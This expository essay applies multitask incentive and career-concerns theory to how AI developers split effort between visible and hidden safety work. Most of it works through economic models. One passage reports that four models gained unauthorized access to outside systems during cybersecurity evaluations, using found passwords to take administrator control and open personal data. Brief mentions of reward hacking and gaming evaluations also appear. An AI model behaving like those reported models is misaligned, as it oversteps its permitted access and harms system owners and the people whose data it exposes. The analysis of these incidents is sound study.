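# Multitask incentive theory and the tilt toward visible AI safety work

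## Measured and unmeasured safety work

Multitask incentive theory is a branch of contract economics that deals with jobs combining several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Its central result is that rewarding the measurable tasks can draw effort away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gave the theory its standard form. One of its examples came from a debate over paying American teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers paid this way may well work harder, but they may also neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill whatever the test covers. Critics argued that a fixed wage would do less harm, and the 1991 model showed that they could be right. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a background text for the economics prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, the result changed how economists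 think about pay and job design.

AI companies do many kinds of safety work, and some are much easier for outsiders to see than others. Companies aren't paid for each piece of this work, but they benefit from being thought responsible. The worry is that this benefit draws their effort toward the visible work, much as a test-score bonus draws a teacher's effort toward what is tested.

Suppose a developer has ten engineers free for six months and two projects they could work on. They could produce an evaluation report, designing and running tests of what a new model can do or tends to do and publishing the results when the model comes out. Or they could protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model. Protecting them takes a lot of work. A report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research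 organisation RAND sorts protection for weights into five security levels. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that there are 38 distinct lines of attack and that the possible attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

Journalists can quote the evaluation report, customers can use it to compare suppliers, and a regulator can ask questions about it. Almost nobody outside the company will see the security work. If it goes well, nothing happens, and outsiders cannot tell a file that survived an attack from one that nobody tried to steal. The company cannot even describe its defences in much detail without helping attackers.

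It is hard to say which of the two projects would make the world safer, because that depends on the model, the tests, and how good the existing security is. Their effects on the company's reputation are much easier to compare.

### Principals, agents and hidden effort

Economists call the party that wants work done the principal and the party that does it the agent. The principal cannot fully observe the agent's effort and has to judge it by results, which also depend on luck. This causes trouble only when the two parties want different things and some behaviour is hard to see. The Nobel Prize text gives the example of a fully insured driver, who may become careless. An insurer that could see every careless act would refuse to pay for the accidents it caused and cover all others in full. No insurer can do this, so drivers have to pay a deductible.

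When a job has several tasks, pay affects both how hard the agent works and which tasks get the agent's attention. This is known as the multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of production workers on piece rates, who may produce more units at lower quality or wear out a shared machine.

With AI developers, the company is the agent. Visible work is safety work whose amount or quality outsiders can observe and credit to the developer. Hidden work is safety work that they cannot observe, or cannot credit to the developer, when they form their opinion of it. The definitions mention credit because outsiders often know something about the industry without knowing what a particular company has done. One commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly the third of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders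 but not attackers with greater resources. Ten engineers could spend half a year closing real security holes without raising their company to the next level, and a customer who had read the commentary would not think any better of the company.

### Many principals and no contract

While a teacher answers to a school district, an AI company answers to customers, staff, investors, governments and the public. These groups all have some interest in its safety work, but none of them has a contract with the company for that work.

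Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a convenient example because in October 2026 it filed the prospectus that American companies must file before they first sell shares to the public. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It must balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board, although the founders and employees together can overrule it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The duty to balance these interests is legally real, but it doesn't tie payment to particular safety work. None of the people whose interests it covers can demand that the company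 assign a given number of engineers to securing its model weights, or would pay more if it did.

These audiences can offer a reputational reward, meaning any gain a company gets from being thought responsible, such as customers, recruits, lighter regulation, or leniency after something goes wrong. Investors are one of these audiences. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to Anthropic's brand and told investors to look in the filing for disclosures on safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring, all of which a company can document and show. The same analyst also wanted investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its best models, so investors who give credit for safety may also object to its cost.

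Governments are harder still to treat as a single principal. Anthropic refused to let its models serve every lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and that customers might delay buying, buy nothing, or ask for extra contractual protections. Those protections would presumably shield buyers from the effects of the dispute, not fund safety work. Yet the day after the prospectus became public, Anthropic announced a wider agreement with another part of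 the same government, the General Services Administration, at a 40 percent discount, according to *Partnerships*, Anthropic's list of its announcements.

Visible safety work can even lead to a penalty instead of a reward. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) highlights the company's warning that its stance on safety could bring heightened scrutiny and "disproportionate regulatory action". A reputation for caution may win over one audience and annoy another, so a company deciding what to publish has to guess which will read it.

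Economists and lawyers call an arrangement that works without a court a relational contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that the parties to such a contract punish a breach by ending a valuable relationship or imposing social sanctions. This is about the closest thing an AI company's audiences have to a contract with it. But customers can leave only over problems they have found out about. Staff are a partial exception because they see some of what outsiders miss.

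### Tilt and displacement

People who complain that reputation distorts safety work can mean either tilt or displacement, and they easily confuse the two. Tilt is a rise in visible work's share of total safety effort. Displacement is an absolute fall in hidden work caused by rewards for visible work. Invented numbers for one company's safety engineers in a single year, under three different assumptions, show how much the two can differ.

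| | Visible work | Hidden work | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reputational reward | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Reward, and the company hires | 88 | 72 | 45% |
| Reward, and headcount stays the same | 55 | 45 | 45% |

In the middle row, the company values the benefits of a good reputation and hires 60 more engineers, 48 for visible work and 12 for hidden work. Hidden work gains 12 people, but its share drops from 60 to 45 percent, which is tilt. In the bottom row, the company hires nobody and moves 15 engineers from hidden to visible work. The hidden share also falls to 45 percent, but here hidden work loses a quarter of its staff, which is displacement. An outsider who knew only the shares could not tell these two companies apart, even though the one that hires does more hidden work than it would if nobody cared about its reputation.

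If total effort is fixed, any effort one task gains must come from another, so tilt and displacement always occur together. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI system with a fixed total. They prove that a system with a limited budget of effort, trained against an evaluation that covers only some aspects of quality, will put too little effort into the aspects left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had earlier applied the 1991 result to AI systems, using the example of a self-driving car that designers can easily reward for arriving quickly but find much harder to reward for making room for other drivers. In both papers the developer is the principal and the machine is the agent. Here the developer is the agent and can increase total effort by hiring.

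Displacement is also a causal claim. Testing it properly would mean comparing a company that faces the reward with the same company in the same year without it, but nobody can observe the second case. Counts from successive years are a poor substitute, because hidden work may grow every year and still be smaller than it would have been without the reward. It may also shrink for reasons unrelated to reputation.

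Competition between developers is the most obvious such reason. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic admitted its success depends on having the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. In the opening example, if product work pulls some of the ten engineers away from both the evaluation report and the weights, hidden work falls, but not because visible work was rewarded.

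Safety choices that seem to be made for reputation can be explained just as well by a company's wish to avoid losing ground to rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on evaluation by independent assessors embedded in the company, and wrote that both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion in this over five years. This is highly visible safety work. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will take in embedded evaluators on its own, but will adopt other measures to pace AI development only if the whole industry does. A preference for praise may not explain this difference, since slowing down alone would also be highly visible and some people would praise it more. But slowing down alone would also make the company lose far more ground to its rivals than hosting evaluators does.

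### Visible need not mean cosmetic

None of these terms describes how much good the work does. An evaluation can reveal a dangerous ability before release, while there is still time to act on it. It can also create bad publicity for the company that runs it. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Mills, one of them used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information.

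Some protective work can also become visible. Distillation attacks are covert campaigns to copy a model's abilities by harvesting its answers on an industrial scale, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested this way by around 90 to 99 percent. Outsiders can give credit for a figure like this. A percentage makes sense here because answers are harvested in bulk, but it would make little sense for the theft of a weights file, which is a single event.

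The distillation case also shows that a company may have its own reasons to do protective work, whatever its audiences think. Copying lets a competitor come close to the frontier for a fraction of the time and money, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping it. Anthropic also said it was concerned that companies had released copied models without safeguards proportionate to their abilities, and that these models could do serious harm in biology and cybersecurity. Most of that harm would fall on people outside Anthropic. Stolen weights raise the same two problems, so a developer will assign some engineers to protect them even without a reputational reward, though possibly fewer than the public would want.

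Some hidden work is good and goes unthanked, but some is wasted. A security team can spend six months on a tool that nobody ends up using, and an internal research project can repeat what another group finished a year earlier. Outsiders won't complain about this waste because they can't see it.

In the theory, the problem with tilt is therefore fairly narrow. The split between tasks comes to depend on what outsiders can see, when it should depend on what each task is worth. Sometimes both would lead to the same split. If the company in the table began with far too few people on evaluations, moving some engineers there could be an improvement, and even the 15 who left hidden work in the bottom row might be doing more good now.

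## How paying for one task can starve another

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher example, a school district that pays a bonus for test scores will get more effort on the basic skills the tests cover. The teaching of higher-order thinking, which the tests miss, could suffer, stay the same or even improve, and the 1991 model shows what the outcome depends on.

### The teacher's choice

The teacher decides how much effort to put into basic skills, t₁, and into thinking, t₂. This effort has a cost to the teacher, C(t₁, t₂), which covers tiredness, lost evenings and anything else the teacher would want compensation for. It also brings the district a benefit, B(t₁, t₂). The district cannot observe either effort. It sees only a test result, x = t₁ + ε, which does not depend on t₂. The noise ε comes from things like an unusually able class, and has mean zero and variance σ².

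The district pays the teacher a wage of b + a₁x, where b is a fixed salary, x is measured performance, and a₁ is the reward rate, the extra pay for each point of x. If a₁ is zero, the teacher earns a fixed wage.

Real bonus schemes often have thresholds and caps, which this linear wage leaves out. But Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in 1987 that, under certain assumptions, a linear wage is the best possible contract for an agent who works over a period and can watch the results come in. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains why with the example of a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. A salesperson who has already reached the target, or has too little time left to reach it, does best to push further sales into the next month. A constant rate per sale removes this incentive to delay.

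The teacher also dislikes risk, and a wage tied to a noisy test is risky. With the preferences that Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, bearing this risk is as bad as losing a certain sum of ½ra₁²σ², where r measures how strongly the teacher dislikes risk. The job is therefore worth this much to the teacher:

a₁t₁ + b − C(t₁, t₂) − ½ra₁²σ²

The salary and the risk term are the same however hard the teacher works. So the teacher only has to compare what effort earns with what it costs, and will add effort to each task until one more unit would cost more than it earns. Write C₁ and C₂ for the marginal costs, meaning the cost of one more unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking. The teacher's rule is then:

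a₁ = C₁ and 0 = C₂

The teacher puts effort into each task until the burden of doing a little more, its marginal cost, equals the task's reward rate. Teaching thinking has a reward rate of zero, so the teacher does it until any more would become a burden. That can still be a substantial amount, because many teachers enjoy this part of the job.

A bonus changes the teaching of thinking only if the two tasks interact in the teacher's costs. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines tasks as substitutes in cost if more effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other, and as complements if it lowers that cost. The change in one task's marginal cost when the teacher does more of the other, written C₁₂, is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. A teacher who has drilled arithmetic all morning may have little energy left to lead a discussion,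 which would make the tasks substitutes. But drilling may also show the teacher what the class has misunderstood and make the discussion easier to plan, which would make them complements.

These definitions concern only costs. Two tasks may be far more valuable together than apart and still compete for the agent's time, and that competition will affect how the agent divides it. For example, releasing an AI model safely might require both good evaluations and good security, even if a developer has to take engineers off one to work on the other.

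### The best reward rate

The salary b only moves money between the district and the teacher. The district can therefore choose the reward rate that maximizes their combined gain, B − C − ½ra₁²σ², and then set b high enough for the teacher to accept the job.

If basic skills were the whole job, the best rate would be:

a₁ = B₁ / (1 + rσ²C₁₁)

B₁ is the district's benefit from one more unit of effort on basic skills, and C₁₁ is how fast the marginal cost of that effort rises as the teacher does more. If the test has no noise or the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best rate is B₁, so the teacher gets the full value of each extra unit. The best rate is lower when the test is noisier, the teacher is more cautious, or C₁₁ is higher. A high C₁₁ lowers it because the teacher barely responds to a reward, so the district would be imposing risk for very little extra effort.

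When the job also includes a task that the district cannot measure at all, the best rate becomes:

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₂ is the benefit of one more unit of effort on thinking, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of that effort rises.

When the tasks are substitutes, the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much less the teacher teaches thinking for each extra unit of basic skills. The extra unit raises the marginal cost of teaching thinking by C₁₂. The teacher was teaching thinking up to the point where its marginal cost was zero, so the teacher now cuts back until it is zero again. Each unit cut lowers the marginal cost by C₂₂, so the total cut is C₁₂/C₂₂ units. The top line of the formula is therefore the value to the district of one more unit of basic skills, minus the value of the lost teaching of thinking.

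The expression C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ in the bottom line is the rise in the reward rate needed to get one more unit of basic skills. It is smaller than C₁₁ because the teacher adjusts the other task at the same time. C₁₂ is squared because the interaction enters twice. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills reduces effort on thinking by C₁₂/C₂₂, and each unit of that reduction lowers the reward rate needed for basic skills by C₁₂.

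To get the whole formula, call this required rise K and suppose the reward rate rises slightly. For each unit of that increase, effort on basic skills goes up by 1/K and the burden of risk grows by rσ²a₁. Each extra unit of effort brings a net benefit of B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ and adds a₁ to the teacher's cost of effort, since the teacher's marginal cost equals the reward rate. The small cut in teaching thinking saves the teacher nothing, because its marginal cost was zero. At the best rate, the gain from a further rise equals the added burden of risk, and solving that equation for a₁ gives the formula.

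### An example in numbers

Suppose the teacher's cost and the district's benefit are:

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + γt₁t₂ − 3(t₁ + t₂)

B = t₁ + 3t₂

The two squared terms make each task harder the more of it the teacher does. The last term in C makes the first few units of each task enjoyable. The interaction C₁₂ equals γ (gamma), and C₁₁ and C₂₂ both equal 1. The district values a unit of effort on thinking three times as much as a unit on basic skills, but can measure only basic skills.

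In the first case, γ = 0.5, so the tasks are substitutes. The teacher's rule gives two equations, a₁ = t₁ + 0.5t₂ − 3 and 0 = t₂ + 0.5t₁ − 3. Their solution is t₁ = 2 + (4/3)a₁ and t₂ = 2 − (2/3)a₁.

| Reward rate | Basic skills (t₁) | Thinking (t₂) | Total effort | Benefit to district (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

As the reward rises from 0 to 3, measured performance triples and teachers' total effort rises by half, but the district's benefit falls by a quarter. A district that looked only at test scores would think the bonus had worked very well.

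The table also shows that displacement doesn't require a fixed total of effort, since the teacher works more at each step and still does less of the unmeasured task. Similarly, hiring more people does not by itself protect a company's hidden work, because the extra work on visible projects may make hidden work more expensive to staff.

The formula explains the loss. One more unit of basic skills is worth 1 to the district but takes away half a unit of thinking, a loss of 1.5, so its net value is −0.5. If risk can be ignored, −0.5 is also the best reward rate, which means the district should charge the teacher for high test scores. At that rate the teacher would put about 1.33 units into basic skills and 2.33 into thinking, and the benefit would rise slightly, to 8.33.

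No district could sensibly run such a scheme. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an agent can often lower measured performance without any effort, and a teacher who paid a penalty for good scores could tell the class to leave answers blank. If the district rules out negative rates, its best rate is zero, so it should pay a fixed wage even if its test measures basic skills perfectly.

More noise in the test does not change this conclusion. The risk term, rσ², appears only in the denominator, so it moves the best rate closer to zero without changing its sign. With rσ² equal to 1, for example, the best rate moves from −0.5 to about −0.29. Whether basic skills deserve any reward depends on the numerator, which reflects the value of the two tasks and how they interact.

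The other two cases change only γ. At γ = 0, work on one task makes the other neither harder nor easier, and at γ = −0.5 the tasks are complements. The next table compares a fixed wage with a reward rate of 1.5 in all three cases, and gives the best rate ignoring risk.

| | Efforts at rate 0 | Efforts at rate 1.5 | Thinking's share of effort | Benefit (B) | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (γ = 0.5) | 2 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 50% to 20% | 8 to 7 | −0.5 |
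| Independent (γ = 0) | 3 and 3 | 4.5 and 3 | 50% to 40% | 12 to 13.5 | 1 |
| Complements (γ = −0.5) | 6 and 6 | 8 and 7 | 50% to 47% | 24 to 29 | 2.5 |

The reward produces tilt in every row, but displacement only in the first row. When the tasks are independent, the teaching of thinking doesn't change. When they are complements, it grows from 6 units to 7, although the district pays nothing for it. The best rate is then 2.5, well above the value of 1 that the district puts on a unit of basic skills, because each unit of basic skills adds half a unit of thinking.

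### The home contractor

The district in the example still got some value from a teacher who stopped teaching students how to think. Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition instead covers jobs that are worthless if the agent neglects the part nobody can measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with a puzzle about building work. Commercial construction contracts often include a bonus for finishing on time, but home remodelling contracts rarely do, even though such a bonus would be easy to include and delays can be very disruptive for a homeowner. Their explanation is that commercial buildings are more standardised, so buyers can specify quality and check it. A homeowner also wants courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which are hard to write into a contract. They concede that the reason could plausibly be that homeowners often change the design during the work, which would cancel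 any deadline.

The model of the contractor rests on three assumptions. (Task 1 is again the measured task, finishing on time, and task 2 the unmeasured one, although the 1991 paper numbers them the other way round in this example.)

First, the contractor's cost depends only on total attention, t₁ + t₂. An hour is equally tiring on either task, so the tasks are perfect substitutes. Second, the contractor will work up to some total, t̄, without any reward for results, because cost is lowest at t̄ and rises only beyond it. Third, the unmeasured task is essential. The homeowner's benefit increases with attention to both tasks, but B(t₁, 0) = 0, so punctual work with no care for quality is worth nothing.

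By Proposition 1, the best linear contract then pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor is risk neutral (indifferent to risk). The proof compares a reward rate of zero with positive and negative rates.

With a rate of zero, the contractor supplies t̄ units of attention and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for the division that gives the largest benefit, B*. B* is greater than zero because the division can include some attention to quality. The contractor bears no risk, so the two sides' combined gain is B* − C(t̄).

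At any positive rate for finishing quickly, the contractor earns nothing extra for an hour spent on quality, which is just as tiring as an hour spent on speed, so he puts every hour into speed. With no attention to quality, the homeowner gets no benefit. The combined gain is then minus the cost of the contractor's effort, minus any cost of risk. The lowest possible cost of effort is C(t̄), so the combined gain is at most −C(t̄), which is at least B* less than under the fixed wage.

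With a negative rate, the contractor loses money by finishing quickly, so he puts all of t̄ into quality. The homeowner could ask for the same division under a fixed wage without exposing him to risk, so a negative rate can't do better than a fixed wage. If the contractor is risk neutral, the cost of risk is zero in all three cases and their order stays the same, which completes the proof.

Suppose a contractor who spends t₁ days on speed and t₂ days on the other task bears a cost of ½(t₁ + t₂ − 4)², and the homeowner's benefit is 4√(t₁t₂). Under a fixed wage, the contractor is happy to work four days, so the homeowner asks for two days on each task and gets a benefit of 8. If the homeowner adds a bonus of 0.1 for each day spent on speed, the contractor works 4.1 days, all of them on speed, and the benefit falls to zero.

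A bonus this small does so much damage because the tasks are perfect substitutes, so the contractor puts every hour into whichever task pays more. In the teacher example, where each task became harder the more the teacher did of it, effort shifted gradually, and a bonus of 0.1 would have changed very little. Later in the same paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employees should get a fixed wage when they also look after an asset whose value nobody can measure. They note that this result also depends on the cost function. If it is a general quadratic one, like the teacher's, the best commission need not be exactly zero.

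Holmström considers a principal who has only a noisy measure of quality, such as customer feedback. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, the principal has to reward both at the same rate, since the agent would otherwise drop whichever paid less. Both rates have to be low, because a strong reward tied to a noisy measure puts a lot of risk on the agent. They fall as the measure of quality gets noisier and reach zero when there is no measure at all. Holmström concludes that a principal can encourage a badly measured task directly, by rewarding it, or indirectly, by paying less for competing work. The 1991 paper also considers job design, restrictions on outside work and ownership of assets as remedies.

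### Work that nobody pays for

Both examples assumed that the agent would do some work without a reward. This is intrinsic motivation, and the results depend heavily on it.

If we delete the last term of the cost function in the teacher example, even the first unit of effort is a burden. With γ = 0.5 and a fixed wage, the teacher then does no work. A bonus for test scores produces some teaching of basic skills and doesn't reduce the teaching of thinking, because the teacher wasn't doing any. The best bonus rate is the same as for a job with a single task. Likewise, if the contractor disliked all work, a fixed wage would get the homeowner no work, so there would be no reason to prefer one.

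Older models of incentives usually assumed that agents won't work unless their pay depends on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain in a footnote that this assumption was harmless when there was only one task, because the effort an agent would supply anyway made no difference to the best contract. With several tasks it can matter a great deal, because unpaid effort is often the only source of unmeasured work, and agents may shift that effort to another task when it is rewarded.

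Paying for one task doesn't reduce effort on the other when the two are complements. In the teacher example with γ = −0.5 and no enjoyment of either task, a reward rate of 1.5 for basic skills leads the teacher to put two units into basic skills and one into thinking. The teacher puts effort into thinking because drilling has made it easy enough to be worth doing.

Pay can also backfire in a different way that is easy to confuse with this one. Gitmez (2017), in *Recitation 10 Notes*, written for an MIT course, discusses the multitask model alongside work by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which paying for a good deed changes what it seems to reveal about the person doing it. People who want to look generous may do less when paid, because they might look greedy. Gitmez also cites an experiment in which day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, and more parents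 came late. Parents had only one task, arriving on time, so the fine can't have drawn their effort to a better-measured one.

In the 1991 model, by contrast, rewards do not change the agent's motives. A teacher on a bonus likes teaching children to think as much as before, but does less of it because the extra drilling makes it more tiring. Rewarding visible work can therefore displace hidden work even when an organisation's people care about the hidden work as much as ever.

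If intrinsic motivation protects unmeasured work, an employer might choose people who have it. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) examines when this is a good idea. In its model, a manager divides a fixed amount of resources between two aims, one measured well and the other badly. The manager knows things about the business that the firm doesn't, and has a preferred way to divide the resources. Rewards help the firm by making the manager use this knowledge, but they also pull resources toward the well-measured aim because the firm relies mainly on the better measure.

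Chaigneau and Sahuguet find that the firm should hire a manager who cares more about the badly measured aim than the firm does. The manager's bias offsets the pull of rewards toward the well-measured aim, so the firm can reward that aim strongly. In the 1991 model, by contrast, weak rewards are best for competing tasks. A biased manager helps most when one aim is measured very well and the other poorly, and when the manager's private knowledge is important. If the measures are perfect or useless, the firm is better off with a manager who shares its priorities.

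An organisation's bonuses may therefore be a poor guide to what it cares about. Chaigneau and Sahuguet use the model to explain why companies that say they are committed to environmental and social goals tie so little of their chief executives' pay to those goals. A company that has hired an executive who already cares about these goals may have good reason to pay for something else. Critics have called the mismatch window dressing, and the pay contract alone can't show which explanation is right.

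### When the measure itself is wrong

The test in the teacher example did measure basic skills, but it covered only half the job. The economist George Baker studied a different fault, where a measure responds to the wrong things or gives them the wrong weight. His paper *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a performance measure by two properties. Risk is the noise in the measure, and distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the value to the principal.

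In a simple example from Gitmez's notes, a teacher's bonus depends on a single exam score that reflects both test-taking skills and social skills, but not in the proportions the government cares about. Suppose the score is 3t₁ + t₂, where t₁ is effort on test-taking and t₂ is effort on social skills, while the benefit is t₁ + 3t₂. The cost of effort is ½t₁² + ½t₂². A teacher paid a rate of a per point will choose t₁ = 3a and t₂ = a. If the score matched the benefit, the best rate would be 1 and the teacher would choose the ideal efforts, 1 and 3. With the distorted score, the best rate is only 0.6, and the efforts are 1.8 and 0.6. Distortion alone lowers the best rate here, since the score contains no noise and the teacher doesn't mind risk.

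With this cost function, neither of the teachers' two efforts makes the other harder or easier, so a higher reward rate increases both, but in the wrong proportions. This distortion can waste a great deal of effort without moving any from one task to the other. Gitmez describes the efforts as substitutes and says that a strong reward would make teachers switch away from social skills, but here they wouldn't.

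In the most extreme distortion, the measure responds to something with no value. Holmström treats manipulation as a second task that raises measured performance and does nothing for the principal. If the principal pays the full value of each measured unit, the agent does the right amount of real work but also collects money for manipulation, so the best rate is below full value. His main example is Wells Fargo, which put heavy pressure on branch managers to sell more products to each customer. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. Holmström and Milgrom give an earlier example of a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to statewide tests of basic skills to improve her own performance rating.

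In AI safety, a developer that trained a model to do well on a published evaluation without making it safer would be manipulating a measure. If the evaluation were entirely sound but running it took engineers away from security, the developer would have the multitask problem from the 1991 paper. A better evaluation would help prevent the manipulation, but it wouldn't return the engineers to security and might draw more of them away.

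### What the theorem does not say

Proposition 1 requires an essential task that nobody can measure, an agent willing to do some of it unpaid, and tasks that compete for the agent's effort, though it is often summed up as a general warning against rewarding what one can measure. Under the theory, rewarding the measured task increases work on the unmeasured one if the two are complements, and leaves it unchanged if they are independent. Which case applies to a particular job depends on facts outside the theory, such as whether the two tasks need the same people and whether doing one produces tools or knowledge that help with the other.

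Displacement isn't always harmful either. If the tasks are still substitutes with γ = 0.5 but their values are swapped, so that basic skills are worth 3 a unit and thinking 1, the best rate is 2.5, assuming risk costs nothing. Effort on thinking, the unmeasured task, falls from 2 units to a third of a unit, but the district's benefit roughly doubles, from 8 to 16.3.

The proposition is also advice for a principal who can consider the whole job when setting the reward. A homeowner who understands the problem can leave the bonus out of the contract. But when a reward comes from many people who each respond to what they happen to see, nobody can leave it out. The agent will still work on each task until its marginal cost equals its reward, whoever sets the reward.

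## When the reward is reputation instead of pay

When a school district pays teachers for test scores, their contract states the reward rate. Each kind of safety work at an AI company has an unwritten rate, which is how much a little more of that work would improve outsiders' opinion of the company, multiplied by what that improvement is worth to the company. Economists study such rates with models of career concerns, which are incentives that arise without a contract because an audience infers ability from present results and rewards it later.

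### Working for an audience that expects it

In 1980 the economist Eugene Fama argued that managers may not need performance pay, because a poor record will hurt them in the job market anyway. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modeled this argument and found that it holds only under narrow conditions. Managers' concern for their careers can help or harm the firm, depending on how closely their own returns align with the firm's.

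Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, set out the simplest version, with two years and one task. The manager's result in the first year is:

y = τ + e + ε

Here τ (tau) is ability, e is effort and ε is luck. Everyone sees y, only the manager sees e, and nobody, including the manager, knows τ. First-year pay is fixed, and second-year pay equals whatever employers then believe τ to be.

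Employers want to pay for ability, but a good result can also come from effort or luck. To account for effort, they work out how hard a manager in this position would choose to work, e*, and subtract it from the result, y. The remainder, y − e*, is a noisy measure of ability. They average this measure with their earlier belief, weighting each by its precision (one divided by its variance). If the earlier belief has precision hτ and the measure has precision hε, the measure gets a weight of hε/(hτ + hε).

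Suppose the two precisions are equal, so the weight is one half. Average ability is 10 and employers expect an effort of 3. A manager of average ability and average luck who makes this effort gets a result of 13. Employers subtract 3 and still estimate the manager's ability at 10, so the effort has not improved their opinion. But if the same manager makes an effort of only 1, the result is 11. Employers still subtract 3, get 8, and lower their estimate to 9.

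Each missing unit of effort lowers the manager's reputation by half a point. The manager therefore works until the marginal cost of effort equals one half, or a little less if next year's pay counts for less than this year's. Holmström compares this to a rat race. The other common name for such models is "signal jamming" (Acemoglu 2024, *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, MIT lecture slides).

The incentive to polish safety reports therefore remains even when the audience isn't fooled. Customers may assume that every AI developer polishes its reports and discount them all accordingly. A developer that stopped polishing would then look worse than it was.

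The incentive depends on employers still being unsure about ability. If ability never changes, employers learn from each result, so the next one changes their estimate less. With the precisions above, the first result has a weight of one half, the second a third and the third a quarter, and effort eventually falls to zero. If ability drifts, employers always have more to learn, so the incentive lasts. This case probably fits AI developers better, because they replace their models every few months and often change staff.

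### Results that reveal nothing about ability

Dewatripont and his co-authors also give a general version in which the agent makes several kinds of effort and the audience sees several results. For an AI developer, "ability" can stand for any lasting quality that outsiders care about but can't observe directly, such as competence or care in handling dangerous technology.

In this version, even a fully public result creates no incentive if it doesn't change the audience's estimate of ability once they have seen the other results. For example, if careful and careless developers can write equally good statements of principle, a good statement shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the developer that wrote it. Visible work earns a reputational reward only if outsiders think it distinguishes better companies from worse ones.

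Better information can also weaken incentives, although in the one-task model above a less noisy result always means more effort. Dewatripont and colleagues give the example of a university that reports an exam only as pass or fail. A student likely to score near the pass mark may work harder than if employers saw the exact grade. RAND's five security levels are similarly coarse and could give a company just below a boundary a strong reason to cross it.

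*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, a companion paper by Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole on government agencies, finds that officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions. Incentives are weaker still when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is pursuing. An outsider who doesn't know where the effort went can't subtract the right amount for effort from each result, so the results reveal less about ability. Someone trying to judge an AI company's safety work from its announcements seems to be in the same position.

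### Famine and malnutrition

India has been very successful at preventing famines since independence, but much less so at preventing everyday malnutrition, which kills far more people. Mani and Mukand (2007), in *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, argue that the success and the failure are connected. A famine kills many people in one place over a short time, so voters notice it and blame the government. Deaths from malnutrition are spread out, and newspapers rarely report them.

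Mani and Mukand turn this into a career-concerns model with two public goods, A and B. The government puts resources ea into one and eb into the other, and the outcomes are:

za = τ + ea + εa and zb = τ + eb + εb

The government's ability, τ, affects both outcomes. Luck has a smaller variance for good A, which makes A the more visible good. Voters see the outcomes but not the resources. They start with a belief that τ is about average, written τ̄, and this belief has precision hτ. The outcomes have precisions ha and hb, and ha is larger. After seeing both outcomes, voters believe that the government's ability is:

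[hτ·τ̄ + ha(za − ea*) + hb(zb − eb*)] / (hτ + ha + hb)

Voters make the same calculation as the employers, but with two results instead of one. They subtract the resources they expect the government to have put into each good, ea* and eb*, from the results, and then take an average weighted by precision. One more unit of good A therefore raises the government's reputation by ha/(hτ + ha + hb), and one more unit of good B raises it by hb/(hτ + ha + hb). If hτ = 1, ha = 1 and hb = 0.25, these weights are about 0.44 and 0.11.

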